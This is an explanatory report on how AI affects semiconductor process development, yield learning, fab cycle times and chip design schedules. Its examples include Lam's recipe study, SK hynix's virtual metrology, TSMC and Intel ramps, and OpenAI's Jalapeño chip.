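One of the unaided runs continued past the limit and reached the target only after $739,000 had been spent. With the engineer's help, the best algorithm cut the cost by half. The algorithm had too little information if the engineer handed over too early, but if the engineer waited too long, the company had already paid for slow fine-tuning that the algorithm did better.

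Much of this gain probably came from the narrower range, where a random recipe was about 90 times as likely to meet the target as in the full range. Kanarik and colleagues estimate that random guessing within the narrower range would have succeeded 13% of the time, more often than any of the algorithms did in the full range.

The $52,000 figure also comes from the best of three algorithms and the best of five handover points, which the team identified only by trying them all. A company developing a new recipe would have to guess when to hand over.

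The search time falls by less than the cost does. The engineers submitted four recipes per batch on average, at $5,000 per batch, so $105,000 would pay for 21 batches. The algorithms submitted one recipe per batch, at $2,000 per batch. Suppose the budget is $52,000, and an engineer spends $30,000 on six batches before handing over to an algorithm. The remaining $22,000 pays for 11 more batches. If every batch takes a day, the search takes 17 days instead of 21, a saving of 19%.

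### From the simulator to real machines

Kanarik and colleagues used a simulator because differences between wafers, machines and measurements would have made a contest on real equipment expensive and hard to interpret. Engineers have to deal with those differences when they develop real recipes. The same recipe on the same machine can produce slightly different holes on two days. On real equipment, the algorithms might have treated this variation as progress when they were close to the target, which is where they did best in the simulation.

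The team adjusted the simulator until it qualitatively reproduced real etching data. In a later talk, *Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development*, Lam's researchers acknowledged that the simulator was "not precisely predictive". The study is therefore good evidence that experts and algorithms have different strengths, but weak evidence that a company would halve the cost of a real recipe. Lam announced in *AI for IC process technology development* (2023) that it was applying the lessons to its own development work.

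Leeftink, Doll and colleagues (2025) got a different result in a test on a real industrial machine. *Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing* describes their search for a recipe for laser dicing, which cuts a finished wafer into separate dies. The task had 11 settings, like the Lam game. To save wafers, the team checked the cuts only under a microscope until the algorithm had found a promising region of settings, then began breaking dies to measure their strength.

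The algorithm's search on production wafers took about three weeks and used four wafers. An engineer typically needs two to four weeks and two or three wafers, so the algorithm saved no calendar time. It did save expert labour, because a technician could run the experiments.

The algorithm's recipe was somewhat better, though. An engineer had used the usual method to develop a recipe that cut 3.01 wafers an hour. The best recipe that the algorithm tested during the search cut only 2.81, but the final statistical model identified another that cut 3.25, an improvement of 8% over the engineer's recipe. An engineer then refined the new recipe by hand and reached 4.03, which was 34% above the original 3.01. The dies were about equally strong.

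In this study the algorithm went first and the expert finished, the reverse of the order that worked best at Lam. The 34% comparison is somewhat generous to the winning recipe, which had both the three-week search and an extra round of expert work behind it. Several of the researchers work for ASMPT, which makes the machine. Leeftink and colleagues think reusing data from similar materials could shorten the search from weeks to days.

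Engineers also have to trust the result. In the Lam study, engineers changed only one or two settings at a time in 95% of their recipes so they could explain what each change did, whereas the algorithms changed many at once. *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films* describes a possible compromise. Researchers let an algorithm optimize a laboratory machine that deposits gallium oxide films, then extracted a rule from its experiments. A person who followed the rule without the algorithm nearly matched its best result after 58 runs.

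Chipmakers can also run fewer experiments by improving their simulations. *Real-to-Sim Calibration of Bosch Etching Simulators with Few-Shot XSEM Data* (2026) corrected a simulator using a small number of real etched samples, 20 of them made with one recipe. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *SK하이닉스, 반도체 공정 분석 30배 가속한 비결은 엔비디아 AI* that SK hynix has trained an AI model to predict the shape an etch will produce. The company's etches have five or more stages, so the number of possible combinations is enormous. Engineers can try many of them on the model and make fewer trial wafers, but SK hynix didn't say how many fewer.

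The 30-fold speedup in that report's headline is for a different calculation, which predicts how heat and mechanical stress deform a chip. Samsung reported an even larger speedup for the same kind of problem, from about a day to a minute or less, according to 박 (2026), in *삼성전자 "엔비디아 AI로 반도체 시뮬레이션 4000배 가속"*. This shortens the simulation, but an experiment on a real wafer takes as long as before.

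### Keeping a process on target

A recipe that works today may miss its target next month. In the deposition of thin films, for example, the film may grow more slowly as the chamber's condition changes. Fabs correct for this with run-to-run control, which adjusts the recipe after each measurement. A simple version changes the deposition time:

new time = old time + λ × (target thickness − measured thickness) ÷ growth rate

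The factor λ, between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of the error the controller corrects after each wafer. Suppose the target is 100 nm, the film normally grows by 2 nm per second, and the recipe takes 50 seconds. After maintenance, every film would be 4 nm too thin without correction. With λ = 0.5, the controller halves the error with each wafer.

| Wafer | Deposition time | Thickness |
|---|---|---|
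| 1 | 50 s | 96 nm |
| 2 | 51 s | 98 nm |
| 3 | 51.5 s | 99 nm |
| 4 | 51.75 s | 99.5 nm |

With λ = 1, the controller would set the time to 52 seconds and hit the target on the second wafer. But if the measurement was wrong and the first film was really 100 nm thick, the second would come out at 104 nm, compared with 102 nm for λ = 0.5. Fabs therefore choose a smaller λ when their measurements are noisy.

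None of this needs AI. However, the controller relies on measurements, and fabs measure only a sample of their wafers because measuring takes time and expensive machines. If a fab measures one wafer in 25, a machine can process 24 more before anyone notices that it has drifted. Control is harder for foundries than for most fabs because they make many products. *Advanced process control by machine learning-based virtual metrology* (2024) explains that film thickness depends on the chip's layout as well as the chamber's condition, so a foundry has to manage each chamber separately.

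### Virtual metrology

Virtual metrology means predicting a wafer's measurements, such as film thickness or etch depth, from the machine's sensor data. Engineers train a model on wafers that the fab has measured, using sensor readings such as temperature, pressure and gas flow. The model then predicts the measurements of the unmeasured wafers, and the run-to-run controller can use these predictions to correct the recipe after every wafer.

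The best-documented deployment is at SK hynix, which has used Panoptes VM in its production lines since December 2022. Gauss Labs, an AI company that SK hynix funded, developed the system. After about a month, SK hynix reported 21.5% less process variation (Moon, *SK Starts Wafer Process AI 'PanoptesVM' Operation..."Volatility Down 22%, Yield Up"*). By February 2024 the reduction was 29%, and the system had made virtual measurements on more than 50 million wafers (SK hynix, 2024). That total probably includes some wafers more than once.

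The 29% came from using the predictions to control thin-film deposition, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Gauss Labs releases AI based Virtual Metrology solution Panoptes VM 2.0*. The baseline is presumably the same process without the system. SK hynix says yield also rose but doesn't say by how much.

How much scrap a 29% reduction prevents depends on how tight the limits are. Suppose film thickness follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5 nm. If the fab rejects wafers more than 3 nm off target, it rejects 4.6% of them. Cutting the standard deviation by 29% lowers that to 0.5%. But if the limit were 6 nm, the fab would have rejected fewer than one wafer in 10,000 to begin with, so the reduction would prevent almost no scrap.

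Virtual metrology predictions can also be poor. *Can Semiconductor Virtual Metrology Work with an Off-the-Shelf Model?* (Li, Hsieh and Cheng, 2026) tested nine models on 3,622 samples from six production conditions. The paper's preferred model, TabPFN-3.5, was pretrained on many artificial data sets, and engineers give it measured examples from each process instead of retraining it. It had the smallest average error under all six conditions.

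Those errors ranged from 35% to 69% of the standard deviation of the measured values. Always guessing the average of a normal distribution would give an error of about 80% of the standard deviation. The model was therefore very useful for some diffusion processes, but only slightly better than guessing the average for another and for thin-film deposition. In etching, an older method, XGBoost, did almost exactly as well. The main benefit may be that engineers don't have to build and maintain a separate model for every process.

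The greatest risk is that conditions change after the model is trained. In a case Li and colleagues cite, an existing model's average error more than quadrupled after an etching line introduced a new product with the same recipe. They didn't test their own model on wafers in production order, so its accuracy could also fall as machines drift. *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2026) also lists drift as one of the main difficulties, along with the shortage of measured wafers for training. A wrong prediction can make the controller push a good process off target, so fabs still need some real measurements.

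### Detecting faults and classifying defects

Run-to-run control can correct a slow drift, but not a leaking valve. To catch such faults, fabs compare each machine's sensor readings with those from normal wafers. The simplest method is to set upper and lower limits for every sensor. A learned model can also detect unusual combinations of readings, such as a normal pressure that the machine maintains only by opening a valve further than usual.

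False alarms are a problem because faults are rare. Suppose a fab runs 10,000 process steps a day and ten of them are faulty. A model that detects 90% of faults and wrongly flags 1% of normal steps would raise nine correct alarms and about 100 false ones. Engineers would soon ignore it unless it also helped them find the cause of an alarm quickly.

SK hynix (2026) describes two uses of virtual metrology besides process control. One compares machines that should produce identical results and finds differences that sampled measurements would miss. The other, in production since 2025, calculates how strongly each input affects the predicted error in overlay, the alignment of each layer with the ones below. This gives engineers a place to start looking for the cause. The company gives no figures for yield or time saved.

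Intel has published more numbers, but they concern the systems that supply the fab rather than the machines that process wafers. In *인텔 팹에 들어간 '에이전틱 AI'…이상 감지 30% 단축·750만 달러 절감*, the Korean journalist 이 (2026) reports that Intel used AI agents over eight months to monitor ultrapure water, cooling, gases and chemicals. Engineers used to wait for an alarm and then gather data from several systems. The agents now collect the data, look for similar cases and draft a work order, which an engineer must approve.

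Intel found anomalies 30% faster and saved about $7.5 million a year in one case alone. It also saved more than 120,000 hours of labour a year, or about 60 full-time jobs. The effect on wafers is harder to judge, because Intel hasn't said how long detection used to take or how often such faults reach the wafers. If, for example, contaminated water spoiled 20 wafers an hour and engineers normally needed ten hours to notice, detecting it in 30% less time would save 60 wafers.

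Defect classification examines the wafer instead of the machine. An inspection machine scans the surface for irregularities, and an electron microscope photographs some of them. A model trained on labelled images then sorts the photographs into types, such as particles, scratches and unwanted bridges between wires. The type is a clue to the cause, since a scratch suggests a problem with handling or polishing, while a bridge suggests one with printing or etching. Automatic sorting saves people from looking through thousands of pictures. It works least well for new kinds of defects, which have few labelled examples and are common while a process is in development.

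More data could help with all these methods. Samsung now shares process data in real time with more than 60 partner companies, mainly equipment makers, and hopes eventually to run fabs without people (박, 2026, *삼성전자, 소부장 협력사와 데이터 공유 생태계 만든다*). Sharing the data makes sense because the equipment makers know their sensors best, but only the chipmaker can see what happened to the wafers.

### Scrap, output and development time

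Reducing scrap, like raising yield, increases a fab's output without speeding up any single wafer. If a fab starts 10,000 wafers a month and reduces scrap from 3% to 2%, it finishes 9,800 instead of 9,700, but the process is not ready any sooner.

Besides virtual metrology, Gauss Labs developed a program that removes noise from electron microscope images. In tests with SK hynix, it cut the time needed to take an image to as little as a quarter, but Gauss Labs expects only 42% more productivity from the measuring machines. By Amdahl's law, these figures are consistent if taking the image accounts for about 40% of the total measurement time. The fab can then measure more wafers or buy fewer machines, but it produces more chips only if measurement was limiting production.

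Running fewer experiments shortens development if those experiments are on the critical path. Suppose a new process node takes 36 months to develop, including six months of sequential recipe searches. Cutting the search time by 19%, as in the example based on the Lam study, would save about five weeks, or 3% of the total. Halving it would save three months, or 8%. Engineers would still have to run wafers through the whole process to check that all the steps work together.

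Better process control can also reduce the number of wafers an experiment needs. When wafers vary a lot, engineers need many of them to tell whether a new recipe has changed the result. The number they need is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so reducing the standard deviation by 29% would cut it by about half, for example from 50 wafers per recipe to about 25. The experiment's duration would fall by less than half, because a fab can process many of those wafers in parallel.

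## Yield learning and the time it takes

Many of the first complete chips from a new process don't work. Engineers have to find and remove the causes one by one, which the industry calls yield learning. It starts during process development, continues long after volume production begins, and probably accounts for much of the one to two years that Wei gives for a ramp.

### Why large chips need a mature process

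The simplest yield model assumes that chip-killing defects land on the wafer at random, like raindrops on paving stones. If D is the defect density and A is the area of a die, the die catches A·D defects on average. The Poisson distribution, which describes random counts of this kind, gives the chance that it catches none:

Y = exp(−A·D)

The table shows this formula's results for a 1 cm² die, roughly the size of a phone processor, and for an 8 cm² die, which is close to the largest a lithography machine can expose at once. About 65 of the large dies fit on a standard wafer.

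| Defects per cm² | Yield, 1 cm² die | Yield, 8 cm² die | Working 8 cm² dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 67% | 4% | 3 |
| 0.2 | 82% | 20% | 13 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% | 29 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 67% | 44 |

Cutting the defect density from 0.4 to 0.1 yields 35% more working dies per wafer for the small chip and 11 times as many for the large one. At 0.4, a phone company can already sell two out of three dies, while a company making a very large AI chip throws away 24 out of 25.

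The same defect density can therefore be good for one product and far too high for another. AnandTech's *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’* calls anything below 0.5 defects per square centimetre usually good, but at 0.5 the large die would yield less than 2%. TSMC's N7 process reached 0.09 only three quarters after volume production began. At that density, the model predicts yields of 91% for the small die and 49% for the large one.

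Real defects tend to cluster, which makes the Poisson model too pessimistic. A scratch may leave 20 defects on one die, but it ruins only one chip. Yield engineers often allow for this with a clustering parameter α:

Y = (1 + A·D/α)^(−α)

A small α means that defects cluster strongly, and with a very large α the formula gives the same results as the Poisson model. With α = 2, the large die yields 15% at a defect density of 0.4 and 51% at 0.1, so learning multiplies output by about 3.5, compared with 11 under the Poisson model.

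Designers can also make a chip that tolerates some defects. Suppose the 8 cm² die has 32 identical cores that fill 80% of its area, and the company sells every chip with at least 28 working cores. A defect in the remaining 20% still makes the chip unsellable. At a defect density of 0.4, each core fails about 8% of the time, so a typical die has two or three bad cores. Under the Poisson model, the company can sell 48% of the dies, compared with 4% if every part had to work. At a density of 0.1, it can sell 85%.

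Accepting up to four unused cores on every chip lets the company launch the chip much earlier in the life of a manufacturing process. Yield learning still nearly doubles the number of chips the company can sell, but the product no longer depends on it completely.

### A simple model of learning

In each learning cycle, engineers choose a change to the process, run wafers with it, test the results and decide what to try next. Suppose each cycle removes the same fraction r of the remaining defects. Starting from a defect density of D₀, the density after n cycles is

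D = D₀ × (1 − r)ⁿ

and the number of cycles needed to reach a given density is

n = ln(D₀/D) ÷ −ln(1 − r)

Going from 0.4 to 0.1 takes about 8.5 cycles if each cycle removes 15% of the remaining defects, and about 4.8 if each removes 25%. Both rates are illustrative. The total time also depends on how long each cycle lasts, as the next table shows for cycles run one after another.

| Length of one cycle | 15% fewer defects per cycle | 25% fewer defects per cycle |
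|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 34 months | 19 months |
| 60 days | 17 months | 9.5 months |
| 30 days | 8 months | 5 months |

Halving the length of each cycle halves the total time. Increasing the amount learned per cycle from 15% to 25% cuts the total time by 43%.

Foundries can't spend almost three years on this, so their fabs overlap cycles. A fab might start a new experiment every 30 days even though each one takes 120. Its engineers then have to choose and start three more experiments before they see the results of the first. They therefore usually learn less from four overlapping experiments than from four successive ones, unless the experiments concern unrelated parts of the process.

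Fabs also run some wafers through only part of the process. To study the metal wiring, for example, engineers can build a few wiring layers on a blank wafer and measure whether current flows through a test pattern. If each layer takes 1.2 days, ten layers take 12 days instead of the 120 needed for a complete chip with 100 layers. But these wafers have no transistors, so engineers can't tell whether a new wiring process would damage them. They still need complete wafers to confirm that the new process works.

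The assumption of a fixed fraction is optimistic for later cycles. Early on, a single cause may account for 30% of failures, and removing it brings a large gain. Later, there may be ten causes that account for a few percent each. These are also harder to study, because a rare defect appears on fewer wafers. Some changes also introduce new defects.

### What determines the length of a cycle

Complete wafers spend most of the learning cycle in the fab. Fab managers usually measure this time in days per mask layer, because a wafer goes through similar steps for every layer. In 2017, Semiconductor Engineering reported an average of 1 to 1.5 days per layer, with 0.8 days at the best fabs. EmbeddedRelated collected other estimates from 2000 to 2019, most of them between 1.3 and 2.5 days.

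The current pace is probably similar. Robinson writes in *Why and How Fabs Should Focus on CT Improvement* that today's products can have close to 100 layers. At van Gerven's figure of 120 days for a typical 2nm wafer, that is about 1.2 days per layer. Rapidus would have to reach about 0.5 days per layer to meet its goal of 50 days.

A remark by Intel suggests that some wafers take even longer. In *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments*, prepared for January 2026, chief executive Lip-Bu Tan and chief financial officer Dave Zinsner (2026) said that Intel had begun shifting wafer production towards server chips in the third quarter of 2025, but that the resulting wafers would not leave the fab until late in the first quarter of 2026. Even if the shift began at the end of September, the wait was at least five months, slightly above the trade association's range of 14 to 20 weeks. The shift may have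 been gradual, though, so this isn't a precise measurement of cycle time.

A foundry can shorten the cycle by removing layers. Before EUV lithography, manufacturers often had to split one dense pattern between two or three masks and repeat the printing and etching for each. An executive at ASML, which makes the EUV machines, told Semiconductor Engineering that EUV could save at least a month at 7nm. TSMC's *Optimized for Mobile and AI* also reports that the additional EUV layers in its N6 process shortened cycle times compared with N7, but doesn't give a number.

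The rest of the cycle depends mainly on queues. Wafers travel in lots of typically 25, and a lot can't leave a machine until every wafer in it is done. At one minute per wafer, that may take 45 minutes including handling. Then the lot waits for the next machine. A standard approximation for the average wait is

wait ≈ V × u ÷ (1 − u) × processing time

u is utilization, the share of available time that the machine is busy. V measures how irregularly lots arrive and how much their processing times vary. If V is 1 and a lot takes an hour to process, the average wait is 4 hours at 80% utilization, 9 hours at 90% and 19 hours at 95%. Going from 80% to 95% raises the machine's output by 19%, but lots wait almost five times as long.

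A fab could avoid most of this waiting by leaving its machines idle more often. But the most expensive EUV machines cost about $200 million each, according to Robinson, so managers are under pressure to keep them running.

A foundry can speed up its experiments, though not the fab as a whole, by running them as hot lots, which skip the queues. This works only if there are few hot lots, because many would have to queue behind one another, and every ordinary lot they overtake has to wait longer. Semiconductor Engineering reports that cycle times are longest when a process is new, so hot lots are most valuable then.

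### What AI scheduling can add

A scheduler decides which lot each machine should process next. Many fabs use simple rules, such as choosing the lot that is furthest behind its deadline. Optimization software or a learned model can look further ahead. For example, a fab may have to clean a lot again if it doesn't enter a furnace within a few hours of the first cleaning, so a good scheduler delays the cleaning until the furnace is about to become free.

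There is little public evidence of what AI scheduling has achieved at the most advanced fabs. Robinson lists schedulers as one possible remedy for long cycle times but gives no measured result for them. Intel (2026) attributed some of its additional output in the second quarter of 2026 to better cycle times but did not mention AI scheduling as a cause.

Robinson gives a worked example of what a fab could gain by reducing variability, which is one aim of scheduling. The example assumes that wafers spend three times as long in the fab as their processing alone would take. Under that assumption, the fab with the most variability can run its bottleneck machines at 80.1% utilization, rising to 84% with less variability and 87% with less still. This would increase output by up to 9%, but wafers would spend just as long in the fab. Robinson, who works for the fab software company INFICON, acknowledges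 that the example may exaggerate the effect.

The fab could instead keep its output constant and shorten the cycle. If a 120-day cycle consists of 40 days of processing and 80 days of waiting, removing a quarter of the waiting would shorten the cycle to 100 days. In the learning model, 8.5 successive cycles would then take 5.6 months less. But a fab with more orders than it can fill has good reason to start more wafers, which would lengthen the queues again.

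Real queues are also harder to predict than the formula suggests. INFICON's *Rethinking Cycle Time Drivers in High-Mix Semiconductor Fabs* analysed 18 months of data from a fab, about 2,200 weekly observations. Variation in processing time had the strongest overall correlation with cycle time, but it was only 0.13, which explains less than 2% of the differences in cycle time. For individual machine types, the correlation ranged from −0.24 to 0.83.

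Utilization affected cycle time less than queueing theory predicts. Among machines that managers didn't treat as critical, the busier ones even had shorter cycle times, probably because they received more staff. This doesn't refute the theory, since people intervened whenever a queue grew, but it means that a scheduler trained on a simple simulation could perform badly in a real fab.

### Faster decisions, slow wafers

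AI can do more to speed up the work before and after the wafers are in the fab, such as diagnosing failures. When chips fail, engineers look at where on the wafer they failed, since a ring of bad dies near the edge suggests uneven etching or deposition, while a line of them suggests a scratch. They also check whether the bad wafers passed through the same machine. A model can search these records in minutes, and it can use defects already sorted by the classification methods described earlier.

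But false leads are as much of a problem here as false alarms are in fault detection, so engineers have to use physical knowledge, and often another experiment, to narrow down the possible causes.

AI can also help choose that experiment, as in the recipe searches at Lam Research, and it can predict results before the wafers are finished. Suppose inspection data after 40 of 100 layers show that a change has almost certainly failed. At 1.2 days per layer, engineers can start a better experiment after 48 days, 72 days sooner than if they had waited for complete chips. But if the prediction is wrong, they abandon a change that would have worked.

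The following table gives illustrative durations for one learning cycle, assuming that AI cuts the time needed to choose an experiment from seven days to two and the time needed for diagnosis from eight days to two.

| Part of the cycle | Complete wafers, without AI | Complete wafers, with AI | Ten-layer wafers, without AI | Ten-layer wafers, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the experiment | 7 days | 2 days | 7 days | 2 days |
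| Processing wafers | 120 days | 120 days | 12 days | 12 days |
| Measuring and testing | 5 days | 5 days | 3 days | 3 days |
| Finding the cause | 8 days | 2 days | 8 days | 2 days |
| Total | 140 days | 129 days | 30 days | 19 days |

As with faster mask computation, the time saved matters most in short experiments. Cutting the same 11 days shortens the cycle by 8% for complete wafers and by 37% for ten-layer wafers.

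AI would help much more if it also made each experiment more informative. If each cycle uses complete wafers and cuts defects by 15%, lowering defect density from 0.4 to 0.1 takes 1,194 days. Faster decisions alone reduce this to about 1,100 days. If more informative experiments also raised the cut to 25% per cycle, the total would fall to 622 days, about half the original time. No chipmaker has published evidence of an improvement that large.

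Some delays remain however good the software is. A chip that works on its first day may fail after two years, because transistors age and current gradually displaces the metal in the wires. Stress tests speed up this ageing with heat and higher voltages. For failures that depend on temperature, the usual formula for the acceleration is

acceleration = exp[(E/k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_stress)]

E is the energy needed to set off the failure, k is Boltzmann's constant, and both temperatures are in kelvin. With a typical E of 0.7 electronvolts, running a device at 125°C instead of 55°C ages it about 78 times as fast. A 1,000-hour test, which takes about six weeks, is then equivalent to almost nine years of use at 55°C.

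Testing more devices at once makes the result more certain but doesn't age any device faster. Raising the temperature further can cause failures that would never occur in normal use. A model trained on older processes could predict lifetimes from the first few days of a test. But a new process may contain new materials or a new kind of transistor, and the test is meant to find out whether they age like the old ones.

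### TSMC's N2

The best public evidence on learning speed comes from TSMC, which compares the defect density of each new process with that of earlier processes at the same stage. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* covers a comparison from April 2025, two quarters before N2 entered mass production. TSMC reported that N2 had a lower defect density than N3, N5 and N7 at the same stage, even though N2 was its first process with nanosheet transistors.

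TSMC's chart has no absolute values, so it can't be converted into yields. It also shows a more mixed pattern than the headline claim suggests. Tom's Hardware notes that N2 started with more defects than N5 and then improved at about the same rate as N3, while N5 had the steepest early drop in defects.

TSMC named production volume and product variety as the main causes of faster learning. Volume helps because more wafers contain more examples of each defect. Variety helps because every design uses different combinations of shapes, so one chip may expose a weakness that another never would. N2 had unusually varied designs. Customers had taped out four times as many designs on N2 by July 2026 as on the 3nm process at the same stage, according to Wang (2026) in *TSMC says 2nm has four times as many tape-outs as 3nm*.

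The volume is less certain. *20.000 Wafer pro Monat* (Niederste-Berg, 2026) put N2 output at 20,000 wafers a month in July 2026, whereas TrendForce had reported 30,000 to 40,000 for the end of 2025. One figure may describe actual output and the other installed capacity.

AI may also have contributed, but TSMC's comparison doesn't separate its effect from those of volume and variety. Yield normally improves faster on a new TSMC process than on its predecessor, and it did so before most of the AI tools described so far were in use. AnandTech reported that N5, which entered volume production in 2020, had fewer defects than N7 at the same stage. SK hynix introduced virtual metrology in its production lines two years later, and TSMC adopted cuLitho later still.

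The next process, A14, may continue the trend. Shilov (2026) reported in *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update* that A14 was progressing faster than N2 had at the same stage. AI tools had become more common by then, but TSMC's engineers had also gained several years of experience with nanosheets.

### Intel's 18A

Intel's 18A process had a harder start. In January 2026, when the first 18A processors went on sale, Tan said that yields matched Intel's plans but were "still below where I want them to be". Six months later, yields were ahead of expectations. The second-quarter *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (Tan and Zinsner, 2026) also report that 18A output had risen by more than 50% in three months, and that the main version of the Panther Lake processor cost about half as much to make as at the start of the year.

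The cost figure is hard to translate into yield because Intel also credited better cycle times and larger production volume. Yield would have had to double to halve the cost of a chip by itself. In October, *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* (Hsiao, 2026) gave a different reduction, perhaps because it covered a different period or range of products.

In November, Tan finally said that 18A's yield had reached 70% (Shilov, 2026, *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer*). He didn't specify which kind of yield he meant. *英特尔CEO确认：Intel 18A良品率已提升至70% 符合全新制程爬坡阶段预期* (凤凰网, 2026) points out that it could be the share of dies that function, the share that also meet their targets for speed and power, or the share that Intel can sell. The industry usually uses "yield" to mean the first.

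Even then, the number means little without the die size. If the 70% applies to a 1 cm² die, the Poisson model gives a defect density of 0.36 per cm². An 8 cm² die made on the same process would yield only 6%, because the whole area would have to be free of defects.

Outside estimates are even less reliable. In July, TechNews' *AMD 也下單？* (2026) reported a market rumour that 18A yield had already reached 85%. For a 1 cm² die, this would mean a defect density of 0.16 per cm², less than half the density implied by Tan's later figure. If each learning cycle cuts defect density by 15%, the difference amounts to almost five cycles. The rumour may have been wrong, or may have referred to a smaller die or a different kind of yield.

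Intel also has less product variety to learn from than TSMC. *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer* (Stan, 2026) reports that Intel mostly used its fabs for its own chips until late 2026. The new customer will use 18A-P, an improved version that entered risk production in June. Since 18A-P is compatible with 18A designs, some of what Intel learns from one version should help with the other.

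Progress on the following process, 14A, has been faster. Tan said in July that its defect density was ahead of where 18A had been. Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected* quotes Zinsner as saying that Intel had not seen such performance since 22nm, a process from the early 2010s. If Intel learned that quickly more than a decade ago, the current pace isn't by itself evidence that AI sped up the work. Tan said in January that Intel had simplified the 14A process, which is another possible reason for the faster progress.

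### Separating the effect of AI

None of these ramps isolates AI's contribution. In TSMC's comparison, the transistor, the customers and the tools all changed, and Intel replaced much of its management during the same period. SK hynix's before-and-after figures for virtual metrology come closer, but they measure variation in film deposition rather than defect density.

A chipmaker with two fabs on the same process could run a better test by using AI diagnosis in one fab and the usual methods in the other, then comparing how much the defect density falls in each learning cycle. The fabs would need a similar mix of products and similar numbers of wafers. Their engineers would also have to avoid sharing discoveries for several months, because a fix found in the first fab would otherwise improve the second as well. Delaying good fixes would be expensive, since more wafers would have avoidable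 defects.

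## OpenAI's Jalapeño chip from first design to volume

Jalapeño, OpenAI's chip for inference (running models that are already trained), is one of the few advanced chips with public dates from the first hires to the planned peak of production. Because AI helped with the design, these dates give a practical measure of how long design takes and how much of that time AI could have saved.

### The schedule

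OpenAI's second chip engineer joined in January 2024, according to The Decoder. Shan and colleagues date the start of design work to mid-2024. In July, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly holding talks with Broadcom and others* (2024) described early discussions with Broadcom, which develops custom chips for other companies and later became OpenAI's partner. Fortune (2024) reported that by October the team had about 20 engineers and hoped to have a chip by 2026.

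OpenAI taped out the whole CoWoS design for Jalapeño, not just the main die, in November 2025. CoWoS is TSMC's method of mounting a compute die and its memory side by side on a piece of silicon that connects them.

When OpenAI unveiled Jalapeño in June 2026, engineering samples were already running AI models at the planned frequency and power. By late August, a second revision of the chip, B0, was being fabricated. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reported that OpenAI expected a limited number of systems in 2026 and more in 2027.

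| Date | Event | Months from tape-out | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Team hiring and design work begin | −16 | Shan and colleagues |
| February 2025 | OpenAI's nine-month count begins | −9 | calculated from OpenAI |
| November 2025 | Tape-out | 0 | Shan and colleagues |
| About May 2026 | Bring-up begins | 6 | calculated from Shan and colleagues |
| June 2026 | Engineering samples run AI models | 7 | OpenAI |
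| August 2026 | Second stepping is in the fab | 9 | Shan and colleagues |
| End of 2026 | Planned first deployment | 13 | OpenAI |
| End of 2027 | Planned date for most of the output | 25 | Shan and colleagues |

The last two rows are still plans. As of early December 2026, OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced that deployment has begun.

Earlier plans have slipped. The Edge Malaysia's *OpenAI set to finalise first custom chip design this year*, a Reuters report from February 2025, gave 2026 as the goal for mass production. Tom's Hardware later reported that an internal target of the second quarter of 2026 had moved to the third quarter at the earliest.

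### Nine months or sixteen

In the summary of its June announcement, OpenAI describes the nine months as running "from design to production," but in the main text it describes them as running from initial design to tape-out. Only the second description fits the dates. At the end of those nine months, OpenAI had a finished layout but no chips, and the production ramp was more than a year away.

Shan and colleagues' 16 months end at the same tape-out, so the disagreement is about when design began.

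Reuters reported on 10 February 2025, just as the nine-month count was beginning, that a team of 40 people expected to finalize their first design within a few months. OpenAI may therefore have counted only the later, more detailed part of the work.

OpenAI may instead have started again with a different design. The chip Reuters described could train models as well as run them, whereas Jalapeño isn't designed for training, and OpenAI calls it a "blank-slate design". But both use TSMC's 3nm technology, high-bandwidth memory and a systolic array, a grid of circuits that passes numbers from one cell to the next while multiplying them. OpenAI hasn't explained how the two chips are related.

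In either case, the team had been working for about seven months before the nine-month count began. A company that already has a chip team and a partner might reasonably plan on nine months. A company starting from nothing should plan on 16 months, or more if hiring is slow.

The August test results came nine months after tape-out and, by Shan and colleagues' own count, more than two years into the program. They describe the results as coming "just 9 months into the program", which adds to the confusion by introducing a second nine-month period.

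### Design's share of the calendar

If Jalapeño reaches volume in December 2027, the work after tape-out will have taken 25 months. The next table adds those 25 months to each count of the design time. The count in the last row starts when the second chip engineer arrived.

| Start of the count | Start to tape-out | Start to volume | Design's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 9 months | 34 months | 26% |
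| July 2024 | 16 months | 41 months | 39% |
| January 2024 | 22 months | 47 months | 47% |

Design takes roughly a quarter of the time from first design to volume by OpenAI's count, and two fifths by Shan and colleagues'. Even with the earliest starting date, its share is slightly less than half. That share will be smaller if the ramp slips into 2028.

Design's share of the time also depends on the end point. If the end point is the first deployment, planned for the end of 2026, design's share would be 41% by OpenAI's count and 55% by the longer count. But that deployment will be small. Shan and colleagues give OpenAI's next goal as 100 megawatts, while the plan for 2027 is 1.3 gigawatts, 13 times as much.

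### How much time AI may have saved

Nobody knows how long Jalapeño would have taken without AI. Futurum considers 18 to 24 months from concept to tape-out fast for a leading AI accelerator. If OpenAI had needed 18 months without AI instead of nine, and everything after tape-out had taken just as long, the time to volume would have been 43 months instead of 34. AI would then have halved the design time but cut the total by only 21%.

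The 18 months are an assumption, and the comparison is generous to OpenAI because Futurum's range starts at the concept, while OpenAI's nine months may start later. Sixteen months is probably the fairer figure to compare with Futurum's range. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* gives a longer norm of two to three years, also from concept to tape-out.

| Assumed design time without AI | Jalapeño's design time | Time saved | Cut in time to volume |
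|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 9 months | 9 months | 21% |
| 18 months | 16 months | 2 months | 5% |
| 24 months | 16 months | 8 months | 16% |
| 36 months | 16 months | 20 months | 33% |

All four rows attribute the entire difference to AI, but OpenAI's announcement also credits Broadcom's expertise in turning designs into silicon and the joint development of hardware and software. Shan and colleagues take the schedule as evidence that AI speeds up chip design, but they also mention heavy spending, pragmatic design decisions and a very capable team. The schedule alone isn't enough to tell how much each factor contributed.

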